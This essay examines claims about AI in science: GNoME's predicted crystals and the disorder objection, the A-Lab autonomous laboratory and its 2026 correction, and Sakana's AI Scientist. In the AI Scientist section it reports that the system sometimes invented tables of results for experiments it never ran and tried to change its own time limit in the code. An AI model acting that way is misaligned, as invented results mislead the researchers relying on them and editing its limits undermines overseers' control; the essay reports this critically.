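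Cheetham and Seshadri also object to the word "material", which they reserve for compounds with a demonstrated function. By that definition, GNoME reported only proposed compounds, not new materials. The objection is partly about vocabulary, but the GNoME paper did claim practical promise, including 528 candidate lithium conductors for batteries. The two chemists reply that the examples contain ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages.

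Some entries are not credible. TbSmF₃₀ has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, and its predicted structure contains fluorine molecules, some isolated and others bridging the metal atoms. Cheetham and Seshadri think it highly improbable that this compound exists at ordinary pressure. They suspect that DFT has difficulty with elements that are gases in their pure form. Other entries are credible but not very new. For instance, K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is almost identical to a known compound with phosphorus in place of arsenic, and chemists expect arsenic and phosphorus to form similar compounds.

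### Atoms that would not stay in order

The broadest objection concerns compositional disorder, in which different elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal. GNoME's method can only produce ordered crystals, where one element occupies each position.

One entry, TbSmSeO₂, contains terbium and samarium, two rare-earth metals with the same electric charge in the crystal and nearly the same size (radii of 0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). GNoME's entry gives each metal its own set of positions. Cheetham and Seshadri regard it as virtually certain that the two would mix in a real crystal, which would then have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, a compound chemists already know. The entry therefore appears new only because the metals are in separate positions, an arrangement that probably would not occur. An extreme case is TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄, which has three similar rare-earth metals in separate positions.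 If they mix, it becomes an ordinary member of a family with three rare-earth atoms for every cobalt atom, which chemists have made with most of the rare earths.

They found signs of the same problem across the whole list. Putting two metals in separate positions creates a difference between places in the crystal that would otherwise be equivalent, which removes some of its symmetry. If GNoME orders atoms that ought to mix, its list should have too many crystals with low symmetry, and it does. The two most common symmetry types in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which collects structures found by experiment, each account for about 8% of that database but only 1.6% and 0.7% of GNoME's list. The four most common types on GNoME's list make up about 35% of it, and all four lack a centre of symmetry, a point through which every atom has an identical partner on the opposite side.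 Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks such a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures.

This comparison covers every entry, so the result can't be due to unlucky sampling. The evidence is still indirect, because GNoME's crystals tend to contain more elements than those chemists have made, and a genuinely ordered crystal with five elements would often have low symmetry too.

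### What calculations at absolute zero leave out

The reason that DFT favors order is a matter of arithmetic. At absolute zero, the arrangement with the lowest energy wins. At higher temperatures, crystals tend toward the lowest free energy, which is the energy minus temperature times entropy. Entropy is larger when atoms can be arranged in more ways. If two metals share a set of positions at random, in fractions x and 1 − x, the entropy per shared position is

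S = −k [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per kelvin. For equal parts this is k ln 2. At 1,000 K (727 °C), the mixed crystal therefore gains

0.0862 × 1,000 × 0.693 ≈ 60 meV per shared position

In TbSmSeO₂, two of the five atoms are on shared positions, so the gain averages 24 meV per atom. That is about twice the network's average error, and a crystal counts as stable under the hull test if its energy is lower than that of competing phases by any margin.

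Whether mixing is favored depends on how much energy the crystal saves by keeping the metals apart. If order saves 20 meV per position, the ordered crystal is more stable at absolute zero, but by this formula the disordered one becomes more stable above about 335 K, or 62 °C. Chemists usually make such crystals at far higher temperatures, and the atoms may stop moving during cooling before they can become ordered. If order saves 150 meV, the ordered crystal is still more stable at 1,000 K. Cheetham and Seshadri mention one ordered variant of a common structure, YRh₂Si, but yttrium, rhodium and silicon differ from one another much more than terbium and samarium do.

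The formula assumes perfectly random mixing on simple positions, but real crystals are more varied. *Classification and statistical analysis of structural disorder in crystalline materials* (Antypov, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes seven types of disordered site and proposes changes to the entropy calculation. The 60 meV figure is therefore a rough guide to the size of the effect and can't be used as a correction for all 384,870 entries.

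### What ten random entries can show

Cheetham and Seshadri had chosen their first examples to illustrate problems, so they also picked ten entries at random from the full list. They found a known structure in the ICSD for every one, usually with higher symmetry than GNoME's version.

Some matches were hard to find. For Hf₄Ir₈N₄NbZr₁₁, they reasoned that hafnium and zirconium are so alike that the two would almost certainly mix, and that niobium would probably mix with them. They then searched for compounds of zirconium, iridium and nitrogen and found Zr₄Ir₂N, which has the same structure if hafnium, niobium and zirconium share positions. The prediction and the known structure had the same symmetry in only one of the ten cases, Ga₂Nb₂₀Os₈. This compound belongs to a well-known family of alloys, and they called it impressive that the method could find new compositions there.

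Ten matches out of ten sounds conclusive, but ten is a small sample. Suppose that a share p of the list has new structure types. The chance of finding none in ten random entries is (1 − p)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

So the sample is compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 26% of entries, or about 100,000 crystals, having new structure types. At least 74% of the list probably has structures chemists already know, but the sample gives little information about the rest.

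A sample of ten random entries can't refute the paper's own figure either. Merchant and colleagues reported more than 45,500 new prototypes, which are distinct structural patterns, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. If each new prototype appeared just once, they would make up about 12% of the list, and ten random entries would include none of them 28% of the time.

The two sides may not be counting the same thing. If terbium and samarium alternate in a known structure, comparison software may register a new pattern where a chemist would see the old structure with artificial ordering. GNoME's partial swaps create this kind of variant. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of their 381,000 stable crystals, or 61%, back to a partial swap. They present this as a success and credit partial swaps with making new prototypes possible. The 61% is also a rough measure of how much of the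 list the objection about disorder could apply to, though some of those crystals combine elements different enough that they would not mix.

### DeepMind's reply and the two meanings of "new"

404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quoted the company's response: "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." The company added that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. It also said that some of the features Cheetham and Seshadri criticised, such as known structures with different elements, were intentional.

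That last point is fair. A compound can have a new composition, meaning a formula nobody has reported, or a new structure, meaning an arrangement of atoms that has no precedent. *Discovery of Crystalline Inorganic Solids in the Digital Age* (Antypov, Vasylenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that changing a known compound's composition step by step is a lower-risk way to look for new materials and can fine-tune their properties. Cheetham and Seshadri accept both kinds of novelty as goals of the field, and say entirely new structure types are rare in nature as well. GNoME only swapped elements into compositions that were missing from the Materials Project and OQMD, so its target was new compositions from the start.

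The reply works less well against the objection about disorder. If the metals in a predicted crystal would mix, the crystal on the list is not the one that would form, even if its formula is new. The reply also doesn't address H₂O₁₁, which Robert Palgrave of University College London cited to 404 Media as a prediction that most high school students could see was wrong.

Cheetham and Seshadri also credited GNoME with producing credible overall compositions, which gave them "confidence that the underlying approach is sound", and they expected the full list to contain some strikingly novel compounds. Cheetham told 404 Media that most of the entries they studied might be credible but were simple derivatives of known compounds. He also complained that no chemist has time to search millions of formulas for a useful one. Leslie Schoop, a chemist at Princeton University, said that scientists already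 knew of about 50,000 inorganic crystals but knew the properties of only a fraction of them.

The GNoME paper's calculations have held up reasonably well. Nobody has shown that the energies are generally wrong, and the 736 matches show that some of the crystals are real. But the claim about materials "known to humanity" lacked support when it appeared, because a calculation at absolute zero does not make a material known. Antypov and colleagues wrote that such predictions offer candidates for the laboratory, "not discoveries themselves". How many of the candidates would turn out to be new compounds is still in dispute.

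A later experiment suggests that AI methods are particularly weak at predicting new structure types. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, grew crystals of GdNiSn₄, a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin, and found an arrangement of atoms that was in neither the ICSD nor the Materials Project. They then gave the formula to two AI programs that generate crystal structures, MatterGen and DiffCSP++. Neither produced the right structure within the allowed attempts, even though DiffCSP++ also received information about the structure's symmetry. GNoME wasn't part of the test. When the researchers supplied the real structure, DFT placed it on the hull, so the difficulty in this case was generating the structure rather than calculating its energy.

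The same study found an error in the data such programs depend on. Earlier researchers had assigned the wrong structure to a sister compound, LuNiSn₄, and the Materials Project listed several related compounds with the same wrong structure. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the correct structure is lower in energy by 36 to 77 meV per atom.

### Predicting disorder from the formula

Cheetham and Seshadri couldn't inspect 384,870 entries by hand. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) trained a program on experimental structures from the ICSD to estimate how many crystals on such a list would be disordered. The program uses only the chemical formula to calculate the probability that two or more elements share a position. In the ICSD structures, mixing mostly happens between similar elements, especially among the rare earths.

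The training and test data came from 118,684 structures, 35% of them disordered. The program classified about 90% of the test cases correctly, compared with 65% for labeling every structure ordered, and its AUC was 0.96. For this internal test, the team divided the structures at random. There were only 79,788 different formulas, so some may have been in both the training and the test data. If so, the 90% somewhat overstates the program's accuracy.

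They then applied the program to a later version of GNoME's list with 554,054 entries. It labelled 84% of them as probably disordered, or 80% with a stricter cut-off chosen to wrongly flag fewer than 5% of the ordered crystals in the ICSD test. For the Materials Project, the range was 39% to 47%.

Jakob and colleagues warn that these estimates are quite uncertain, because GNoME's formulas are unlike those the program learned from. An X-ray program has the same difficulty at a new hospital. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) gives an idea of how different GNoME's formulas are. It used another program to pick out the GNoME crystals that chemists could probably make. Among the selected crystals with four elements, 81% contained three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made.

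Even so, the program would have to be badly wrong for disorder to be unimportant. Suppose that only 35% of GNoME's entries were really disordered, the same share as in the experimental data, and that the program caught every one. To reach a total of 80%, it would also have to flag a share f of the ordered entries, where

0.35 + 0.65 × f = 0.80, so f ≈ 0.69

That is, it would have to be wrong about 69% of the ordered crystals on GNoME's list, after being wrong about fewer than 5% of those in the ICSD. That could happen with very unfamiliar formulas, but it would be a huge increase in error. The team also tried the program on Cheetham and Seshadri's ten random entries, and it flagged nine as disordered. The two chemists had judged all ten to be artificially ordered, so this result supports the program's ability to recognise disorder but not its ability to recognise order.

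Jakob and colleagues suggest why GNoME would collect disordered compounds. The Materials Project and OQMD grew out of the ordered part of the ICSD, since DFT can't easily handle crystal positions shared by different elements. A compound that chemists had made only in a disordered form could therefore be missing from both databases. GNoME looked for compositions missing from both, so its search may have favored compounds that don't form ordered crystals.

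*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. In a sample of 50,000 GNoME crystals, an automatic search found a possible disordered parent already on record for 0.73%. The researchers call this a lower bound, because a crystal can be prone to disorder without anyone having made and reported the disordered form. When they inspected GNoME structures by hand, they could link many of them to plausible disordered parents. The 0.73% doesn't contradict the 80%, which is a prediction of what would form in a laboratory, not a count of the recorded parents a search could find.

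A disordered compound may still be worth making. Jakob and colleagues note that the ordered version can give a rough idea of the disordered compound's properties, and they call databases such as GNoME invaluable. The problem is claiming that the predictions are new. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, a 2026 review, describes the central challenge for AI as recognising when an ordered prediction only approximates a disordered compound that chemists already know.

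### Attempts to make predicted compounds

Only laboratory work can show which predicted compounds would form. The A-Lab team tried this with robots, but their results led to a separate dispute about identifying the products. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues at the University of Florida have since run a test, described in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They count a prediction as successful only if the predicted ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before.

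They chose 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project, OQMD or a third database, Alexandria, listed on or near the hull. They melted the elements together with an electric arc, let the samples cool, and then heated some of them at 1,000 °C for a week. They used X-ray scattering to determine how the atoms in the samples were arranged.

| What formed | Number of targets |
|---|---|
| The predicted structure, or another ordered one slightly higher in energy | 8 |
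| A disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Another disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several other substances | 11 |
| Something unidentified, without the predicted structure | 4 |

Three of the eight successes in the top row were entirely new compounds: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Three others had already been reported, which the group learned only when it searched the literature more thoroughly after making them. Of the remaining two, one had a formula that researchers had reported in 1974 without working out its structure, and the other was a new composition in a structure already known for the same three elements. The count of disordered products is uncertain. In three of the ten cases, the X-ray data fitted the ordered structure equally well, partly because iron and cobalt atoms scatter X-rays almost identically.

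The databases often differed on which compounds were stable. Of the 31 targets listed in more than one of them, 14 were below the hull in one and above it in another. Even GdPt₂Ge, one of the clear successes, formed the structure favored in Alexandria rather than the one in OQMD, where the group had found it.

The experiment also tested the disorder program on new compounds. The program gave 14 of the 34 targets a probability of disorder above 50%, and the group could not confirm an ordered structure for any of them. Nine of the 14, including the three ambiguous cases, produced a disordered version of the prediction, compared with only one of the 20 targets with lower probabilities. This is better evidence for the program than its score on the ICSD, although the sample is small and consists entirely of metallic compounds suited to arc melting.

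Di Gianluca and colleagues found that 11 targets met three conditions: a probability of disorder below 20%, a position below the hull in OQMD, and a structure that stays stable when its atoms vibrate. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. But the group derived this rule from the same 34 results, so it needs to be tested on new compounds. Compounds that didn't form in an arc furnace might still form by another method.

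Other groups' results have ranged from complete failure to near-complete success, according to the Florida group's summary. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 predicted compounds containing sulphur or selenium and made none. Gautier and colleagues tried 16 predictions from one well-understood family of compounds, and 15 formed in the predicted ordered structure at compositions nobody had reported. Their six purest products were at least 130 meV per atom below the hull, well above the 60 meV per position that mixing contributes at 1,000 K. The median margin for the Florida experiment's eight successes was about a fifth as large.

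The 34 targets did not come from GNoME's list, so eight out of 34 is not an estimate of how many GNoME crystals would form. If the disorder program is even roughly right, a random sample from GNoME would contain a higher proportion of disordered compounds than one from the Materials Project. Selecting GNoME entries that combine dissimilar elements and lie far below the hull might give much better results than either random sample.

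## Whether the product was identified correctly: the A-Lab

The Florida group made its samples by hand and still couldn't tell, in three cases, whether the product was ordered. The A-Lab had the same difficulty in 2023. Its robots did the chemistry and its software identified the products, so its success rate depended on how well the software could identify a powder.

### How the laboratory worked

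*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose compounds for the laboratory to make. They started with crystals that the Materials Project listed as theoretical, meaning absent from the ICSD, and that lay on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. They dropped compounds with radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes extracted by software from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 should be stable in air, and the team picked 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

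For each target, a program trained on published recipes searched for similar known compounds and adapted their ingredients to produce up to five recipes. Another program chose the temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. Software then estimated which substances the sample contained and how much of each. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the laboratory moved on to the next target. Otherwise, a planning program used what had formed to propose another recipe.

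The best example of the planning program's work is CaFe₂P₂O₉. Several recipes produced calcium phosphate and iron phosphate, which release only 8 meV per atom when they combine into the target, so the reaction stalled. The program then selected ingredients that formed a different intermediate compound, which releases 77 meV per atom when it reacts to form the target, and 75% of the product was the target.

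The article first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. That version reported that the A-Lab made 41 novel compounds within 17 days, 71% of its 58 targets. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes, 37% of which produced their target. Two more targets formed after people repeated the heating under different conditions, bringing the total to 43. The team wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis.

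The speed made this remarkable. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* that a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years. The A-Lab team didn't ask chemists to attempt the same targets, so the comparison with humans was only implied.

### What an X-ray pattern can show

The chemist Robert Palgrave criticised the article on X soon after it appeared. Leslie Schoop, another chemist, then suggested that they do a full analysis together. Their group posted a preprint on ChemRxiv on 8 January 2024, and PRX Energy published the final version in March as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Most of their objections concern what the X-ray data can establish.

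In powder X-ray diffraction, a machine aims X-rays at a powder and records how strongly it scatters them at each angle. A crystal consists of repeating layers of atoms. If the layers are a distance d apart, the waves they reflect are in step at an angle given by

λ = 2d sin θ

where λ is the wavelength and the peak appears at 2θ. With the copper X-rays that most laboratories use (λ = 1.54 ångströms), a repeat distance of 4.20 ångströms gives a peak at 21.1°. The positions of the peaks reveal the distances in the crystal, and their heights depend on which atoms are where.

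Compositional disorder can remove some peaks. In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, one of the two targets that needed human help, the metal atoms in one layer are half nickel and half magnesium, and those in the next are all magnesium. This pattern repeats every 4.20 ångströms. At 21.1°, the waves from the all-magnesium layers are exactly out of step with those from the mixed layers. Because the layers differ, the waves don't quite cancel, and a small peak remains. If nickel and magnesium are spread randomly across all the layers, every layer is the same on average, so the waves cancel completely and the peak disappears.

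The A-Lab's pattern has no peak there. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the product was an ordinary mixed crystal of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, a long-studied series. The product's repeat distance supports this. At 4.203 ångströms, it is about a quarter of the way from that of pure magnesium oxide (4.214) to that of nickel oxide (4.172), as expected if one metal atom in four is nickel. The product therefore had the right composition but lacked the predicted order.

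In other cases, the A-Lab's X-ray patterns can't show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin and antimony differ by only one electron per atom, so a crystal in which they alternate gives almost the same pattern as one in which they mix. The A-Lab reported five compounds of lead, antimony and another metal, which in one case was tin. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986, and Leeman and colleagues could explain the tin sample's pattern with the known disordered compound and some tin oxide. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal order should be at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

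### How a mixture can pass for a new compound

A chemist usually interprets a powder pattern with Rietveld refinement. The chemist proposes a list of substances, and software calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts their amounts, the sizes of their crystal cells and other details until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The result shows how well that proposal fits, but not whether another would fit just as well, so the chemist also has to test the known substances that could have formed from the same ingredients.

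For example, the A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several strong peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious ones with four known substances. About 44% of the sample was barium tin oxide, and 21% was a disordered compound in which tin and zirconium share one set of positions equally. The rest was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting ingredients, which suggests that the reaction hadn't finished.

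The A-Lab used a program to do the refinement. According to the article's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on only eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other substances. The program learned to reduce the overall mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. Leeman and colleagues object that this mismatch can rise as much from a slightly wrong peak shape, which is often harmless, as from a missing peak, which may mean the whole structure is wrong. Palgrave told Chemistry World (2024) that the refinement was at a "completely novice human level".

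### The critics' count

The team had classed seven of the 43 products as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues counted the problems they found in the other 36, and a single compound can have several.

| Problem | Compounds, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify anything | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
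| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, with no evidence of order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the ICSD | 3 |

The third row accounts for two thirds of the total. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none of these problems. The critics accepted that the A-Lab had made it and probably two others, which would be a success rate of 3 out of 58, or 5%. But other researchers had already reported all three, so the critics concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

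That criticism is a little harsh in the case of CaFe₂P₂O₉, which mineralogists described as a natural mineral in 2023, after the A-Lab team had submitted its article. The team can't claim the discovery, but the prediction that the compound could exist was right.

The 24 cases in the third row are not equally strong. For Mg₃NiO₄, a peak that the predicted structure should produce is missing, which is evidence against that structure. The same is true of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the partial successes, whose ordered form would have a very strong peak at 17.9°. For the tin and antimony compound, the X-ray data hardly favor either version. Leeman and colleagues choose the known one by Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume something new when something familiar explains the evidence. That is a sensible rule for judging a claim of discovery, but it doesn't prove that the ordered crystal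 was absent.

They also had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, did not know the instrument's settings, and published their own fits for only some of the compounds. They say these fits are not definitive. Their analysis is therefore stronger evidence that the A-Lab article had not demonstrated any new material than that every product was already known.

### Ceder's reply

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project with Yan Zeng, answered Palgrave's first criticisms on LinkedIn in December 2023. He agreed that a person could do a better refinement, but wrote that the aim was "to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not what a human could do with its data afterwards. He also presented further data that he thought confirmed the products. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, these data showed that the products contained the right ingredients.

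The first point is a fair defence of untidy fits, since a laboratory can choose useful next experiments even if it sometimes misidentifies a sample. But the same fits were the evidence for the 41 successes, and an autonomous laboratory has to be able to identify what it has made. Finding the right elements in a sample is also weak evidence of success, because an ordered crystal, its disordered version and a mixture of simpler compounds can all contain the same elements.

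Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in the work, told Chemistry World that the approach was very interesting and deserved publication in a leading journal. She thought that a knowledgeable person would have to determine what the laboratory had made until AI systems learned to consider that different atoms can share a position in a crystal.

### The correction of January 2026

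Nature published a correction on 19 January 2026, more than two years after the original article. The team had refined all the patterns again by hand, this time checking whether known substances other than the target could explain the peaks, and reviewers assessed the new analysis. Szymanski and colleagues kept 40 compounds on the list of successes but marked four of them as inconclusive, because known compounds have patterns too similar to the target's. They removed a 41st compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data (data leakage). Leeman and colleagues had already pointed out that chemists reported a disordered crystal with exactly that composition in 1970.

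| | 2023 article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 | 36 |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Recipes that produced the target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |

Dairaghi describes the result as a 12% rate of misattribution. That figure seems to come from the five compounds dropped from the list of 41, but the team did not say that any of them was misidentified. Four are uncertain, and the fifth was dropped because it was in the training data.

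The 36 compounds in the corrected article are also not the same 36 that the critics examined. The critics' set included the two compounds made with human help and left out the partial successes. Much of the large gap between the 36 confirmed compounds and the critics' three comes from the definition of success. The corrected article counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version forms. Leeman and colleagues reject this because order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties, and because the disordered version is often the one chemists already know.

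The two sides also have different standards of purity. For each of its 36 successes, the team reports that it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, but warns that many samples contain a lot of other material. In the critics' fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆, the disordered compound that makes up 21% has the same overall formula as the target. Under the corrected article's definition, even that fit would mean that the target was present, though at far less than the 50% at which the laboratory was supposed to stop.

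The team's own reviewed re-analysis supports a narrower form of the claim that the A-Lab made most of its targets. No outside group has confirmed it by repeating the syntheses and examining the products with other methods. Measurements of individual grains could show whether the expected elements were together in one crystal, and neutron measurements can distinguish some elements that are hard to tell apart with X-rays.

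### What happened to "novel"

The team has dropped its claim of novelty, saying it meant only that the compounds were new to the prediction platform. It removed "novel" from the title and replaced "discovery" with "synthesis" in the abstract. It also deleted the statement that 52 targets had no previous synthesis reports, and the corrected article says that the same or closely related compositions had already been reported for many of them. The copy in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a summary line announcing 41 novel compounds.

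The corrected supplement lists one of these earlier reports for 44 of the 57 targets and none for the other 13. The original successes, together with the two compounds made with human help, include 38 of the 44 targets with an earlier report but only four of the 13 without one. Compounds with known relatives may be easier to make, especially for a program that adapts published recipes. The software may also have mistaken known relatives for the targets, or the team may have searched the literature more thoroughly for compounds the laboratory had made.

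The critics dispute all four compounds that had not been reported before. They consider the original fits for three of them, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄, too poor to support any conclusion. The fourth, CaNi(PO₃)₄, should have almost the same X-ray pattern as a known compound with nickel in place of the calcium, so the data can't show that any calcium entered the crystal.

The A-Lab may well have correctly identified its KNaTi₂(PO₅)₂ as the ordered crystal it was aiming for, but chemists had first reported that crystal more than 30 years earlier. The critics thought the product was probably a known disordered version, but the supplement cites a 1991 study that found sodium and potassium mostly or completely ordered in this compound.

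The corrected article still says that the A-Lab made more than two materials a day. That rate doesn't include the time people later spent checking the results. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robot laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. According to Dairaghi, the A-Lab group has since published a new method for interpreting X-ray patterns that passes ambiguous results to a human expert.

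## Whether an accepted paper reports sound research: automated scientists

Other chemists can in principle repeat the A-Lab's syntheses and examine the powders. An automated scientist produces a paper, which researchers usually judge by peer review: a few people from the same field read it and recommend accepting or rejecting it. The makers of the AI Scientist first used their own program to review its papers, and later relied on the human reviewers of a conference workshop.

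### From idea to finished paper

The first version of the AI Scientist starts from a template, a small working program written by people. One template trains a simple language model on the works of Shakespeare. A general language model such as GPT-4o then proposes research ideas that build on the template, each with a plan for an experiment. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and drops ideas that are too close to published work.

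For each remaining idea, a coding assistant called Aider changes the template and runs the experiment. If the code crashes, Aider receives the error message and tries again, up to four times. After each experiment, the system takes notes and plans the next one, up to five. It then makes graphs, fills in a blank conference paper section by section, and searches Semantic Scholar again for work to cite. Finally, the reviewing program scores the paper.

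Lu and colleagues tried four language models on three topics, which makes 12 runs. Adding up their results gives these totals.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Ideas, including a few supplied by the team | 616 |
| Ideas that passed the novelty check | 515 |
| Ideas whose experiments ran | 317 |
| Finished papers | 290 |

The team's claim that such papers can exceed a top conference's acceptance threshold is based on the reviewing program's scores, and the threshold is 6. The best paper in one run of 38 papers scored 6, and none of the 252 papers in the other 11 runs scored above 5. Average scores ranged from 2.0 to about 4. So the claim is true of at least one of the 290 papers, if reaching the threshold counts as exceeding it.

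### Errors the makers found themselves

Lu and colleagues examined one of the better papers in detail. It proposed splitting a small model that generates shapes into two branches, one for the overall form and one for fine detail. The main numbers in the paper matched the experimental records, and the shapes did improve. But because of a coding error, the branch for fine detail never received its intended enlarged input. The paper also named the wrong graphics processor, because the system had no information about which one was used. On one dataset, an error measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, and the paper called this a "3.3% improvement".

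The team suspected that the method worked for a different reason than the paper gave. They put the system at the level of a beginning researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works.

They list many general limitations. The system often proposed similar ideas in different runs, and sometimes programmed an idea incorrectly in ways that were hard to notice. It had trouble telling which of two numbers was larger. Some of its language models got impressive scores because data leakage gave them access to the text they were supposed to predict. An early version had instructions to include certain extra experiments in every paper, and it sometimes made up a whole table of results when it hadn't run them. When experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to change the time limit in the code.

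Lu and colleagues therefore advised readers not to take the papers' scientific content "at face value" and to treat the papers as hints of promising ideas. This advice is far more cautious than their abstract, where they announce "the beginning of a new era in scientific discovery in machine learning".

### An outside test with film ratings

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the system on a subject they knew well, the energy use of recommender systems (programs that suggest films or products). Baumgart, a third-year undergraduate, did the programming. The group had to spend 15 hours building a template first, although they had assumed a written request would be enough. They used GPT-4o as the language model and a standard collection of 100,000 film ratings as data.

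Beel and colleagues supplied two ideas, and the system added ten and labelled all 12 as novel. One was micro-batching, a well-known way of training a model on small groups of examples. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which the group had supplied. Other papers in Semantic Scholar already described it under the same name. The group blames the search method, which matches keywords and doesn't compare the content of the ideas.

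In the outside test, coding errors kept the experiments for five of the 12 ideas from running. The other seven worked, a success rate of 58%. That is no worse than the rate Lu and colleagues had reported for their three GPT-4o runs, in which experiments worked for 69 of the 136 ideas that passed the novelty check, or 51%.

The experiments that did run had bigger problems. Cross-validation tests a model several times on different parts of the data, and the e-fold method saves computing by choosing a suitable number of parts. The system planned to try two, three, four and five parts, but its code always used two, and it didn't rerun the ordinary method for comparison. The results made the e-fold method look better than ordinary cross-validation, which is impossible because the method can only save energy. Another paper presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as progress on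 energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up.

Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Four had structural faults such as missing figures or a placeholder reading "Conclusions Here". The typical paper cited only five sources.

The system's reviewing program recommended rejecting all seven papers, but it overlooked the most serious errors. Beel and colleagues also gave it ten papers written by people, five of which human reviewers had accepted. The program rejected nine and accepted one that the human reviewers had rejected, so it must have rejected all five that they had accepted, although Beel and colleagues report four. Ten papers are too few to measure the program's accuracy, but since it rejected nearly all of them, its rejection of the seven bad papers is weak evidence that it can recognize bad research.

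Beel and colleagues were still impressed by how little money and human work the papers required. The seven papers cost $42 in language model fees and took about 25 hours of human work, or roughly $6 and three and a half hours each. The researchers estimated that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours to write something similar. They thought the papers resembled the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, which they considered remarkable for a machine.

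The test covered one topic, one small dataset and one template. It also used GPT-4o, although Lu and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote better papers. The test therefore can't show how often the system fails in general, but it does show that the system's "novel" label was very unreliable and that people had to check the code before believing a result.

### Three papers at a workshop

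*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version of the system that needs no template. It writes its own code and tries several programs at once. If a program crashes or produces unclear graphs, the system marks it as faulty and may try to repair it. Otherwise it builds on the working program that a language model judges most promising. The search therefore branches like a tree, whereas the first version of the system could only keep changing a single program.

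The team tested this version at "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference. Workshops usually have lower standards for papers than the conferences they belong to. This one welcomed papers about ideas that didn't work, which probably suited a system whose ideas often fail. The organisers and the conference leadership agreed to the experiment. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

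People chose which papers to submit. The system produced about 20 ideas from the workshop's theme, and about 20 more after the team asked for practical applications. The team picked three of these ideas, had the system carry out each one several times from different random starting points, then picked the best manuscript for each. Nobody edited the code, results or text of the chosen papers.

One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored too low for acceptance. The organisers said the first paper would very likely have been accepted, but the team withdrew it, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand, because researchers had not yet settled how to treat work written entirely by AI.

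One accepted paper out of three is weak evidence of how good the system is. Suppose that each of three papers independently has a 30% chance of acceptance. The chance that reviewers reject all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance that at least one gets in is about 66%. A team with such a system could probably announce an accepted paper, even though reviewers would reject most of its submissions. With one acceptance in three submissions, the 95% confidence interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

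Choosing the best manuscripts further raises the chance of success. Suppose that only 5% of a system's manuscripts are good enough for the workshop, but the team can recognise a good one. If the team chooses each submission from ten manuscripts, the chance that it is good enough rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

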